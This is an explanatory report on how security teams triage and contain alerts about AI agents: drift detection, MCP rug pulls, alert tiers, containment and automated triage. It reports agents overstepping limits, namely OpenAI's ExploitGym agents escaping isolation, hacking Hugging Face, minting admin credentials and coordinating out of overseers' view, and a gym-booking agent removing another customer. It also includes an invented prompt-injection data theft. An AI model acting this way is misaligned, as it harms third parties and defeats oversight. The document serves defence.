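AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends versioning prompts, safety settings and tool permissions, and approving changes to them through the same process as code. It also recommends regularly comparing test and production systems and raising an alert for any difference that no approved change explains. This would find, for example, a safety setting that someone switched off during an emergency and forgot to restore.

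The more reliably a company records its changes, the more strongly a missing deployment event suggests a compromise. In the invented example, a deployment event fits 70% of harmless alerts. If better records raised this to 95%, the ratio for a missing event would be 90% ÷ 5% = 18 instead of 3. The probability that the alert with the new credential and the large transfer is a compromise would then rise from 55% to 88%.

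Signatures make it harder to forge or alter a record, but they do not prove that an update is safe. In May 2026, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages through the TanStack project's own release system. The packages carried valid cryptographic proof of origin. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* found that the same wave hit Mistral AI's developer kits and UiPath's kits for building agents. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another malicious package with valid proof of origin.

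#### Comparing versions of a tool

An MCP server can start out harmless and become malicious later, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that the programs connecting agents to these servers do not warn users when a tool's definition changes. A company can detect changes by storing a fingerprint (a hash) of each tool's description and code, and checking that it still matches before every use. Hashing the description alone isn't enough, because the code can change while the description stays the same.

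*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed an MCP registry for 89 days and found that rechecking only the tools that have changed before misses changes. It recommends combining fingerprints with regular sweeps of all tools.

A customer can't see a remote tool's code, but can check for changes by sending the tool the same questions from time to time and comparing the answers. *ProbeID* (2026) tested this on 16 tasks in which some tools had been replaced. Blocking tools that failed the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but also reduced the number of tasks the agents finished from 15 to 9. One tool that reports current conditions gave a different answer every time, although its version had not changed. Another appeared to change after 69 days because someone had renamed a folder on the computer running the test.

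#### Replaying fixed tasks

A team can run the same tasks on the old and new versions of an agent before a release. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much changed:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here *x* is a task, and *g* gives the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing, escalating or authorising an action. If 20 of 500 tasks end differently, D is 4%. Agents are partly random, so the team should also run the old version twice. If 15 tasks differ between those two runs, 20 differences between the old and new versions are only weak evidence that the agent's behaviour changed.

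*RADE* warns that D misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. The poisoned postmark-mcp would have scored zero, because both versions sent the email. To catch the change, the test would also have to record the recipients. Replays can also miss a backdoor that waits for a trigger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the same objection to behavioural monitoring, which cannot recognise a triggered response without knowing the trigger.

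After an alert, the analyst can also replay the input that preceded the deviation through the old and new versions, using an isolated copy of the system with fake data. If both versions contact the strange domain, the release probably did not cause the connection. The analyst can then remove a suspicious document from the input and try again. If the connection disappears in repeated runs, the document is the likely cause.

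#### Staged releases and waiting

In a staged release, the team updates a few copies of an agent first and leaves the rest on the old version. Both groups receive similar requests at the same time, so new customer questions or a change by the model's provider should affect them equally. Behaviour that appears only in the updated copies probably comes from the update, but the update itself could be malicious.

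Waiting before installing outside software gives other people time to find a problem. The attackers published the bad MemOS versions between 2:23 and 5:55 a.m. UTC, according to 林, and Zanki's warning appeared at about 9:17 the same morning, so a one-day delay would have been enough. The bad postmark-mcp version came out on 17 September 2025, and OSV listed it nine days later, so a week would have been too short. Delays also postpone security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

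#### Asking the owner

The person responsible for the agent may know about a change that was never recorded. The analyst should contact them by phone or in person, or at least through an account that can't be controlled by the agent or through the person's suspect account. Otherwise, an agent that can read and send that person's email could reply to the analyst itself. In the MemOS case, a message to the maintainer's GitHub account might have reached the attacker.

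Before mentioning the domain, it also helps to ask the owner what they changed yesterday. People can easily say yes to a plausible suggestion, so an answer that names the right tool without prompting is much stronger evidence of a deployment change than a yes.

### What researchers have measured

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a separate baseline for each goal an agent pursues. When an agent moves from writing reports to answering customers, the system would compare its behaviour with its past work with customers. If its behaviour shifts while the goal stays the same, the system raises a warning. An attacker might exploit this by changing the agent's stated goal, so the design also checks that goal against the agent's behaviour and other evidence.

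MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 artificial scenarios, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. These figures are for the whole six-part system, so they do not show how well the separate baselines work. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and logs and judged the results. Wang and colleagues excluded poisoned software from the study.

The paper defines its "false positive rate" of 0.0121% as the share of detections that were wrong, and its test scenarios were built around violations. That share would be much higher for the same detector in a SOC where nearly every alert is harmless.

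Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious MCP servers. MCPShield sends each server harmless trial requests before use, limits and records what the server does while running, and later compares its recent behaviour with earlier behaviour. It raised the share of attacks that agents resisted from 10.05% to 95.30%. Trial requests caught only 2% to 55% of rug pulls, depending on the model used as judge, and the later stages caught most of the rest.

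The results for rug pulls look different when each model's result is divided by the share of harmless servers it wrongly flagged, as in the last column.

| Model | Rug pulls stopped | Harmless servers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.25% | 2.35% | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.48% | 3.21% | 30 |
| Kimi K2 | 78.54% | 3.53% | 22 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.74% | 12.06% | 7 |
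| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.50% | 18.82% | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.19% | 29.41% | 3 |

DeepSeek stopped the most rug pulls, but a warning from it is much weaker evidence than one from GPT-4o-mini. If one server in 1,000 had turned malicious, a warning from GPT-4o-mini would be right about 4% of the time and one from DeepSeek about 0.5%. These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, most models probably checked only 17 harmless servers, five times each. Newer models may do better.

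Neither study tested whether a detector could tell a company's own legitimate release from an attack at about the same time. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists a broader open question: how monitors can separate legitimate changes in an agent's goals from hostile ones without restricting useful agents too much.

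## Assigning the tier and taking the first action

Even after checking the deployment record, an engineer may not know why an agent behaved oddly, but still has to choose a tier. Ben Naim gives signs of each tier, a first action, and conditions for moving an alert to a higher tier.

### ARMO's criteria

| Tier | Signs | First action | Move up if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info-only | A known person or service account started the activity. The chain of steps is short. Each value is within the agent's usual range, even if the combination is new. There is no new destination and no text resembling an injected command. | Record it and tag it for review in working hours | The pattern recurs in several sessions within a short time, a second agent shows it, or the deviation exceeds a limit set by the team |
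| Attack attempt | The agent repeats a call with varied arguments, and each call fails differently. Database commands or file paths appear in fields that never held them. The agent asks for things just outside its usual range, such as a neighbouring table. Nothing has succeeded. | Open a high-priority ticket, tell the person on call without paging, and start investigating | An attempt succeeds, several agents show the same probing at once, or the arguments look coordinated (sequential values, for example) |
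| Active attack | The agent has completed an action it never performed before, such as writing with a tool it used only for reading, or sending data to an unapproved destination. | Page the incident commander, contain the agent and trace what it reached | (Top tier) |

Ben Naim wants SOCs to keep their info-only records because these show what unusual but harmless behaviour looks like for a particular agent. After an active attack, the team reviews earlier alerts to see whether someone should have caught the attack sooner.

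An alert about a healthy agent can meet the top-tier criteria when the agent does something new. In the harmless version of the 2:14 a.m. alert, a new currency-conversion tool contacted a domain missing from the approved list. The alert can't be info-only, because the destination is new, and it fits the top tier, because the agent sent data to an unapproved destination. An engineer who followed the criteria literally would page the commander and cut off the agent. Ben Naim's article has no step for checking recent releases, although Hirschberg, ARMO's chief technology officer, describes one elsewhere.

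It works better to define the boundary by what the organisation permits the agent to do than by the agent's past behaviour, which causes the difficulty. The currency tool's domain is then inside the boundary, because the team approved the tool and only forgot to update a list. A forbidden table stays outside, even if the agent has read it every day for a month.

Technical permissions are often too broad to serve as this boundary. A support agent may have a tool that can email anyone, but nobody meant the agent to send 10,000 customer records to a stranger. The boundary has to include the agent's purpose, and someone has to write that purpose down before the first alert arrives.

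### Tiers and severity labels

Many SOCs already sort alerts by severity. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists the alerts that its Defender for Cloud product can raise about AI systems, each with a severity label. Of the 12 types for agents, six are High, four are Medium and two are Low. The table compares some of Microsoft's labels with the tiers that the same alerts could belong to. (A jailbreak is an instruction meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and Tor is a network that hides a user's address.)

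| Microsoft's alert | Severity | Possible tier |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt, blocked | Medium | Attack attempt |
| Jailbreak attempt, detected but not blocked | Medium | Attack attempt, or active attack if the agent obeyed and crossed a boundary |
| Anomalous tool invocation | Low | Any of the three |
| Access from a Tor address | High | Info-only if a customer uses Tor for privacy, attack attempt if the visitor is also probing |
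| Phishing link in a user's message | High | Info-only if a customer pasted the link to ask whether it was genuine |

The two jailbreak alerts have the same severity, but when the filter hasn't blocked the attempt, someone has to read what the agent did next to find out how it ended. Microsoft explains that an attempt may get through because of the filter's settings or because the filter was not confident. An unblocked attempt may well be less likely to be a real one, but it still needs a quicker look than a blocked one, whose outcome the analyst already knows.

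"Anomalous tool invocation" is the closest of these to ARMO's baseline alerts. A Low label is reasonable for the type as a whole, since most unusual tool calls are harmless. But the same alert could be the first sign of a theft of customer data. A SOC that paged someone for every High alert and left every Low one until morning would page someone at night about a customer's choice of browser and leave the alert about the theft until the next day.

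Severity is still useful within a tier. If two attack attempts arrive together, the analyst should start with the one that could do more damage.

### Four questions in order

Ben Naim recommends putting the scheme into a runbook of one page, which staff can read before each shift. Four questions would fit on it:

1. Did the agent complete an action outside its permitted boundary?
2. Is there any sign of hostile input or probing?
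3. Does a legitimate cause explain the whole deviation?
4. What could this agent reach?

The first check is whether the action completed, because this matters most and is usually quick to confirm. The network log shows whether a connection went through, and the tool's result shows whether a read returned any data. Finding hostile text in a long transcript takes longer.

| Completed crossing | Hostile input or probing | Legitimate cause | Tier |
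|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Confirmed or not | Active attack |
| Yes | No | Not confirmed | Active attack |
| No | Yes | Not confirmed | Attack attempt |
| No | No | Not confirmed | Attack attempt if the agent could do serious harm, otherwise info-only |
| No | Yes or no | Confirmed | Info-only |

The last row covers outside firms that companies hire to test their defences. Their probing is real but authorised. The analyst should confirm the authorisation with whoever hired the firm, since an intruder could claim to be a tester.

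As in the deployment tests, a cause that accounts for only part of the deviation does not count as confirmed.

The fourth question decides cases where the first three turn up nothing. Suppose two agents each make one unexplained call to an unfamiliar tool. One answers questions using public help pages, and its alert can wait until morning. The other can issue refunds and read home addresses, so someone should look at its alert now. An agent's reach includes anything it could do with passwords or keys it can find, which may be much more than its own account allows.

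### A support agent's morning

In this invented example, an online furniture shop has an agent that answers customers' emails. The agent is allowed to read the orders table and the returns policy and to send replies, but not to read the payments table in the same database.

At 8:30 the team releases a tool that looks up parcels with a courier. At 9:05 an alert fires on the agent's first call to this tool and first connection to the courier's domain. The analyst finds the tool, the domain and a new credential in the release notes. The transcript shows a customer asking where a sofa is and the tool returning a delivery date. The analyst marks the alert info-only, records the reason and adds the domain to the approved list.

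At 10:20 the agent tries to read the payments table, and the database denies access. Over the next five minutes the agent tries seven more times, first with a customer number, then with an email address, then with slightly different table names. The release has nothing to do with payments, and no customer seems to have asked about a payment. Nothing has succeeded, so this is an attack attempt rather than an active attack. The analyst opens a high-priority ticket, messages the person on call and begins reading the session's transcript and attachments.

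The analyst is still reading at 10:41 when one of the agent's requests succeeds. The agent has found a copy of the payments table that someone made for a report and never locked, and the request returns 1,200 rows. The alert is now an active attack because the agent has completed a forbidden read. The analyst pages the commander and starts blocking the agent's outgoing connections. At 10:42, before the block takes effect, the agent emails the rows to an address that doesn't belong to any customer.

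The team then saves the agent's memory and logs, revokes its credentials and traces the damage. It finds that an attacker hid the instructions in an attachment, so it needs to know whether any other session opened that attachment, as well as whose details were in the email. It should also reopen the 9:05 alert. The courier tool was probably harmless, but the analyst cleared it when there was less reason for suspicion.

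The analyst assigned the right tier each time, but the agent still emailed the data out. It sent the email a minute after the successful read, too soon for anyone to respond reliably. However, the first refused read came 21 minutes before the successful one, and in that time the analyst could have required a person to approve the agent's outgoing emails, which would have slightly delayed replies to customers. Ben Naim's middle tier includes an investigation but no such limit on the agent, and a SOC would do well to add one for any agent that can both read private data and send messages.

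### Weak points in the criteria

#### Healthy agents also retry

Ben Naim's main sign of an attack attempt is repeated calls with varied arguments, but healthy agents make them too, as Codex did when Sophos kept blocking its download of Python. Bazalgette (2026) suggests a reason in *When AI Agents Go Off Script*: a person who sees "permission denied" usually understands that they aren't supposed to go further, while an agent may treat it only as the failure of one method. Bazalgette works for Darktrace, which sells monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

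There could be many such alerts. Suppose a company's agents run 2,000 sessions a day, the agent tries to use a broken or forbidden tool in one in 100 of them, and it retries with variations in half of those. That makes 10 harmless "attack attempts" a day. If each takes an hour to triage, they would occupy more than one full-time analyst.

An agent seeking a particular file will often keep trying different methods to get it, whereas probing tends to move from one target to another. This is only a rough guide, because a hidden instruction may also name a single target. A better check is whether the user's request requires what the agent is trying to reach. Codex needed Python for its task, but the furniture shop's agent did not need payment details to answer an email.

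Even an agent with an innocent purpose may have to be stopped if it keeps working around a refusal, because it may eventually succeed.

#### Coordinated attempts in the top tier

Ben Naim defines an active attack as a completed crossing and says that failed attempts do not justify a page. But under the same article's rules, an alert goes into the top tier when several agents probe at once or the failing arguments look coordinated, even if nothing has succeeded. An engineer handling such an alert therefore has contradictory instructions.

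Both conditions also have ordinary causes, so the team could page the commander about an expired password. If the password to a shared database expires, 40 agents may begin failing in the same minute. An agent that reads a long list page by page will request pages 1, 2 and 3, and every request will fail.

There is still a good reason to act early against a real attack on many agents. Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious document to 40 agents, and each has a 5% chance of obeying it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one obeys is:

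1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

The true figure could be lower because identical agents tend to succeed or fail together, but waiting for the first success would still be a poor plan. A SOC could resolve the contradiction by paging for coordinated attempts only when someone has found hostile input or ruled out an outage. It would then have to define the top tier to cover crossings that have happened or will probably happen before an investigation could finish.

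#### No measured error rate

Ben Naim gives no error rates, so it is unknown how often two analysts would put the same alert in the same tier, or how many real attacks would end up in the lowest one. Analysts could easily disagree, because the criteria don't define "several sessions", "a short window" or "coordinated", and Ben Naim tells teams to choose their own limit for deviations. A team could get a first estimate of agreement by giving two analysts the same 50 old alerts and comparing their answers.

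### Incidents without an attacker

In two incidents in 2026, agents crossed serious boundaries with no attacker directing them.

#### The gym booking

In the Australian gym case, a user who worked for an AI company asked an agent to book a place in a morning class, according to *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user* (Sharma, 2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster ABC. The agent was called OpenClaw and ran on Anthropic's Claude. A flaw in the booking software let the agent reserve classes months too early, and the agent removed the other customer from the waiting list without being asked.

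GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate treats the case as an example of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. The directorate also warns in its guidance of "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves its goal but in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

The agent's unauthorised change to the gym's records could have triggered an alert at the gym or at a company running the agent. The gym would treat it as a completed breach by an outsider, whatever the outsider's motives. The company would call it unsafe use by its own agent. For both, the first action would be to stop the agent.

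#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The second incident was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated system, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material that would help them with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

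The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The report also describes several earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to | Leaders of incident response did not know about the message board in early July |
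| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service | Responders found that agents had taken it over, shut it down and revoked credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping ExploitGym and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

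The break-in at Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July, was over by 19 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The 27 June alert is the most useful one for testing the tiers. The responders investigated, identified the right source, and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. That is a completed crossing, so it called for containment. OpenAI does not explain why the staff let the test continue. They may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test are expected to hack. That would be a legitimate cause for attacks on the test's targets, but not for movement through OpenAI's own network.

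Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI contained the agents on 5 July, but after tests resumed, agents found another way to the internet by 8 July. An earlier stop would have helped only if the team had used the time to learn how the agents were cooperating. At least two groups of employees had seen the message board by then, so better sharing of earlier alerts might have helped as much as assigning a higher tier.

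Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the Hugging Face incident, wrote for SANS that the agents' early probes were each too minor to be escalated. This supports Ben Naim's rule that a repeated info-only pattern should move to a higher tier. An analyst who sees one probe at a time can't apply that rule, so software or a person has to count probes across sessions.

Researchers in a government-backed safety assessment in July also found 19 occasions, across 10 test runs, when agents acted on their own in ways that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to insert something harmful into an open-source software project. A SOC could classify that as an attack attempt, even though no attacker was involved.

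### Whether to add more routes

Cases like these suggest two extra tiers, one for unsafe use and one for alerts whose cause nobody can determine. Forrester, a research firm, says that security leaders must now choose between starting an incident response and opening a ticket to correct the agent's behaviour, a choice they have never had to make before.

A separate "unsafe use" route could be practical because these cases need different follow-up. The agent's owner has to change its permissions or instructions, and there may be no intruder to look for. The name "active attack" can also mislead people. Among the AI-related alerts Intezer counted, unsafe use was far more common than real attacks, so a company with many coding agents might find that most cases in its top tier had no attacker. Staff who hear "attack" may suspect a colleague who only gave an agent a badly worded task.

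But an analyst would have to know the cause before choosing this route. Hugging Face did not know the cause when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model was behind it, and it called whoever was responsible "the attacker". It still closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines. On 19 July OpenAI likewise had no sign that its alert was connected to Hugging Face, so both companies had to act on what the agents had done.

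Cases of unsafe use also differ in urgency. An employee who runs a coding agent with its permission prompts switched off may need only a message the next day, but an agent deleting another company's bookings has to be stopped. If all unsafe use followed a single route, both cases would get the same first action.

Keeping three actions and recording the cause in a separate field makes more sense. The analyst can fill in that field later as an attacker, unsafe use, a benign trigger, a false positive or undetermined. Magonia's *What Framing Security Alerts as a Binary True or False Positive* similarly recommends that, for ordinary alerts, analysts record whether the rule worked separately from whether the activity mattered. A SOC could also rename ARMO's top tier "contain now" to avoid calling every incident an attack.

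An "undetermined" tier would accurately describe many alerts, but analysts may leave alerts there without resolving them. An alert with no confirmed cause still needs a deadline for resolving it and a first action, which analysts can choose based on what the agent can access.

OpenAI has since adopted such a deadline for its research systems. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it improved that monitoring after learning what these agents had done.

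The rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. If the company applied the same rule to a customer service agent, it would have to accept some needless interruptions, which would leave customers without answers rather than delay an experiment.

### Containing an agent

Containment can mean anything from withdrawing one tool to shutting down every copy of an agent. Each measure leaves something running or unprotected.

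| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one tool or permission | One kind of action | The agent can look for another way to do the same thing |
| Block outgoing connections | Data leaving the organisation | The agent can still change internal systems |
| Revoke all the agent's credentials | Access to systems that check them | The agent may have copied or created others |
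| Isolate the software from other machines | Further spread | Earlier changes to other machines remain |
| Shut the software down | Everything the program was doing | Someone may restart it with the same credentials, and its memory is lost |

Ben Naim chooses between isolation and revocation based on which boundary the agent crossed. If the agent escaped its container (the sealed-off space where a program runs) or reached another machine, the team isolates the software and checks its neighbours. If the agent used a database or service in an unauthorised way, the team revokes the permission and finds out who granted it.

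Some cases require both stopping the agent and revoking its access. The furniture shop's agent misused its access to a database, but revoking that access would not have stopped it from emailing the rows it had already read. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns against stopping the program but leaving its credentials valid, because the agent can then start again with the same access.

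Revoking the agent's known credentials may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI says responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. A team in that position has to look for every credential the agent could have read or created, and can't fully trust sensors the agent might have been able to control.

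#### Saving evidence or stopping the agent first

AWS recommends saving a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations, then revoking its credentials, then notifying the systems that depend on it. Ben Naim wants the agent isolated before any investigation begins. These recommendations can be compatible, because software can copy an agent's memory without anyone stopping to study it.

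Stopping an attack conflicts with saving the evidence when copying the agent's memory is slow. If an agent is sending out 500 records a minute and the copy takes three minutes, it will send another 1,500 records before the copy is finished. Shutting the agent down first would end the theft, but it would also erase the agent's memory, which might include the attacker's instructions.

A team can usually contain an agent without losing evidence by blocking its outgoing connections first. The program keeps running, so its memory survives, and the team can then copy the memory and revoke the agent's credentials. The block should cover all destinations, because an agent that can't reach one server may try another. If the agent is deleting internal records, however, the team has to withdraw the agent's write access first. If neither measure works immediately, the team should shut the agent down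 and accept the loss of evidence.

#### The cost of stopping a healthy agent

If an agent answers 240 customers an hour, a mistaken stop of 30 minutes leaves 120 people waiting. AWS suggests preparing a safe fallback for each process that depends on an agent, to handle the work when the agent is unavailable. The furniture shop could send emails to a human queue. It would need to test this beforehand, and AWS recommends testing containment every quarter.

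Narrower measures are less disruptive. Darktrace, Bazalgette's employer, recommends interrupting only the abnormal activity and letting the rest of the agent's work continue, which is also what its product is designed to do. This suits an attack attempt well but is riskier after a completed crossing, when the team doesn't yet know everything the agent has done.

Outsiders can also abuse automatic containment. If one hostile email is enough to shut down a support agent, anyone who can send an email can close the shop's customer service. An automatic shutdown should therefore depend on what the agent did, such as reading a forbidden table. Hostile text in its input can trigger a milder measure.

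#### Who may decide

A decision to contain an agent often can't wait for a meeting. AWS recommends automatic containment within minutes of a severe alert, with a manual option for responders. In an article for SANS, Lee says the post-mortem calls for each agent to have a named human owner and for someone to be authorised in advance to shut it down. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC asks organisations to keep an emergency shutdown for agents.

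Ben Naim instructs responders to an active attack to page the incident commander first, but does not say who may contain the agent if the commander doesn't answer. A company should settle this in advance so that an analyst isn't looking for permission while data is leaving. An analyst on duty should be able to block outgoing connections or withdraw a tool without asking anyone. Shutting down an agent that takes payments might need the commander's approval, but the analyst could go ahead if the commander doesn't respond within a few minutes.

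Restarting is less urgent, so it can require more people. AWS recommends that more than one person approve it. OpenAI is clarifying who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart, and it now reviews each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume.

#### Lowering a tier

Ben Naim gives conditions for raising an alert's tier but none for lowering it, so an analyst might lower it because the agent has gone quiet. That is a poor reason, since the agent may have finished or may be waiting for its next task.

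An analyst can downgrade an attack attempt to info-only after finding a legitimate cause for the whole deviation and confirming it from a source the agent can't alter. For example, if the agent kept asking for a table because a release had misspelled the table's name, the release files would show the error and a corrected version should end the requests. If the analyst finds hostile text but the agent ignored it, the alert should stay an attack attempt until someone has checked the other agents that received the text.

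The team should downgrade an active attack only if it turns out that the agent didn't cross the boundary or was authorised to. If no attacker was involved, the recorded cause and the follow-up change, but the tier doesn't, because the agent has still shown that it can cross the boundary. Containment doesn't change the tier either. The team can end the incident once it knows how the agent got through, has closed that route, replaced any credentials the agent could have taken and checked other agents with the same access. After the containment of 5 July, OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the people in charge did not yet understand how the agents were communicating, and tests resumed two days later.

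An analyst who lowers a tier should keep the original tier in the record, along with the reason for the change. If a second alert arrives a week later, the next analyst can see that a colleague once thought the agent was probing, and why they changed their mind.

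## Automated triage

Software can do some of this sorting. Intezer's product closed 81.7% of AI-related alerts without human input. How safe that is depends mostly on what evidence the software requires before it closes an alert.

### The steps of machine triage

A triage system does roughly what an analyst does:

1. Gather context. For the 2:14 a.m. alert, this includes the agent's latest release, the session's transcript and the amount of data sent.
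2. Group related alerts. Ten refused connections from one agent become one case.
3. Classify the case as harmless, suspicious or hostile.
4. Close it, queue it for working hours or escalate it to a person at once.

Gathering context takes time because each lookup depends on the one before. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for a university SOC. It checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, then finds the internal machine that contacted the address and the person who uses that machine. Analysts used to copy these values from one browser tab to the next.

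Grouping can reveal an attack made up of small steps. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published infrastructure. In one of the grouping methods tested, each account or machine has a risk *r* between 0 and 1, and a new warning sign of weight *w* raises it:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Two signs of weight 0.5 bring the risk to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. Risk halves every six hours, so if the second sign came six hours after the first, the risk would reach only 0.625. Another version also passes some of the risk to linked accounts and machines. Among attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, this raised the share detected from 62% to 81%, within the same limit of ten false positives a day.

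### Rules, classifiers and language models

Systems differ most in how they classify a case.

| Method | How it would judge the 2:14 alert | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Checks whether the agent's release record lists the domain | Staff can read it and predict its answer | Covers only cases that someone foresaw |
| Trained classifier | Compares it with similar alerts that analysts have already judged | Learns from work the SOC does anyway | Has little to go on when an alert is new, and repeats analysts' mistakes |
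| Language-model investigator | Reads the transcript, searches the logs and writes a conclusion | Can follow up an unfamiliar case | May stop too early or believe text that an attacker wrote |

Detection rules can work poorly on attack types they weren't tuned for. In Canale's results, rules with exceptions for known harmless activity caught 85% of attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 22% of attacks of ten types added later.

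### A classifier trained on analysts' decisions

Sophos's AACT system predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into an alert, and closes the alert if the probability is low enough. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) found that the system's most useful input was how often analysts had recently investigated alerts of the same type at the same customer. AACT also considers how analysts handled other alerts about the same accounts and machines, and how long ago this type of alert last appeared.

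In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Sophos put the false-negative rate at 1.36%, based on a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed but analysts judged instead. In all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert also raised another alert that AACT handled correctly. Sophos traced both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

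It isn't clear what the 1.36% false-negative rate is a share of. Such a rate normally means the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed. With that definition, if 13% of alerts deserved investigation, as in Sophos's development data, AACT would have wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts. If the rate is a share of the alerts AACT closed, the number is about 26,000. Sophos says the rate amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert a week per customer.

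Turcotte and colleagues also compared AACT with simpler and more complex methods on a public dataset of simulated attacks. AACT missed 9.0% of malicious alerts. A baseline that looked only at how often each type of alert had been malicious missed 12.4%, so most of the benefit came from this simple statistic. DeepCASE, a neural network that groups sequences of alerts for analysts to label, failed to identify 33.0%, but it left most of those unscored rather than calling them harmless.

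### Language models that close alerts too easily

A language model can investigate an alert even if analysts have never seen one like it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,247 alerts recorded during a simulated four-day attack on a company network, 225 of which came from the attack. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could search the recorded logs before deciding whether to close or escalate each alert.

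Of five common ways of organising the investigation that were tested, the simplest, a single pass with up to three searches, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four used more searches, a majority vote or the model's review of its own answer, and the worst of them missed 70.2%.

The logs of these investigations suggest several reasons:

- The model often treated an empty search as a sign of innocence. One method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.
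- Reviewing its own work made the model less accurate. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
- Four of the five methods found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing ends the investigation.

#### A stricter rule for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among three language-model roles. The first gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, the second looks for contradictions or missing evidence, and the third decides. AIDA closes an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or its search was complete enough, and it counts an empty search as a gap in the evidence.

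AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier methods. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds to process.

The debate between the roles probably did little to reduce missed attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first role alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as all three together, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The third role mainly prevented needless escalations, since all 31 verdicts it overturned in the main test concerned harmless alerts. The fall in missed attacks more likely came from the first role's stricter treatment of empty searches. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network, which may have helped.

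The test was also narrower than the number of alerts suggests. Two detection rules about rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. In hindsight, escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts and outperformed AIDA. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning, which belongs in the attack-attempt tier. Only two came from an attacker gaining higher privileges, and AIDA missed one of them.

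#### A newer model in a simulated company

GPT-4.1 was 18 months old when the study appeared, but newer models can make similar mistakes. Canale gave Google's Gemini 4 a set of grouped alerts covering 39 detected attacks. The model reduced false positives from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it closed every alert for 12 of the attacks, so analysts would not have learned of them. A smaller Gemini model missed 17.

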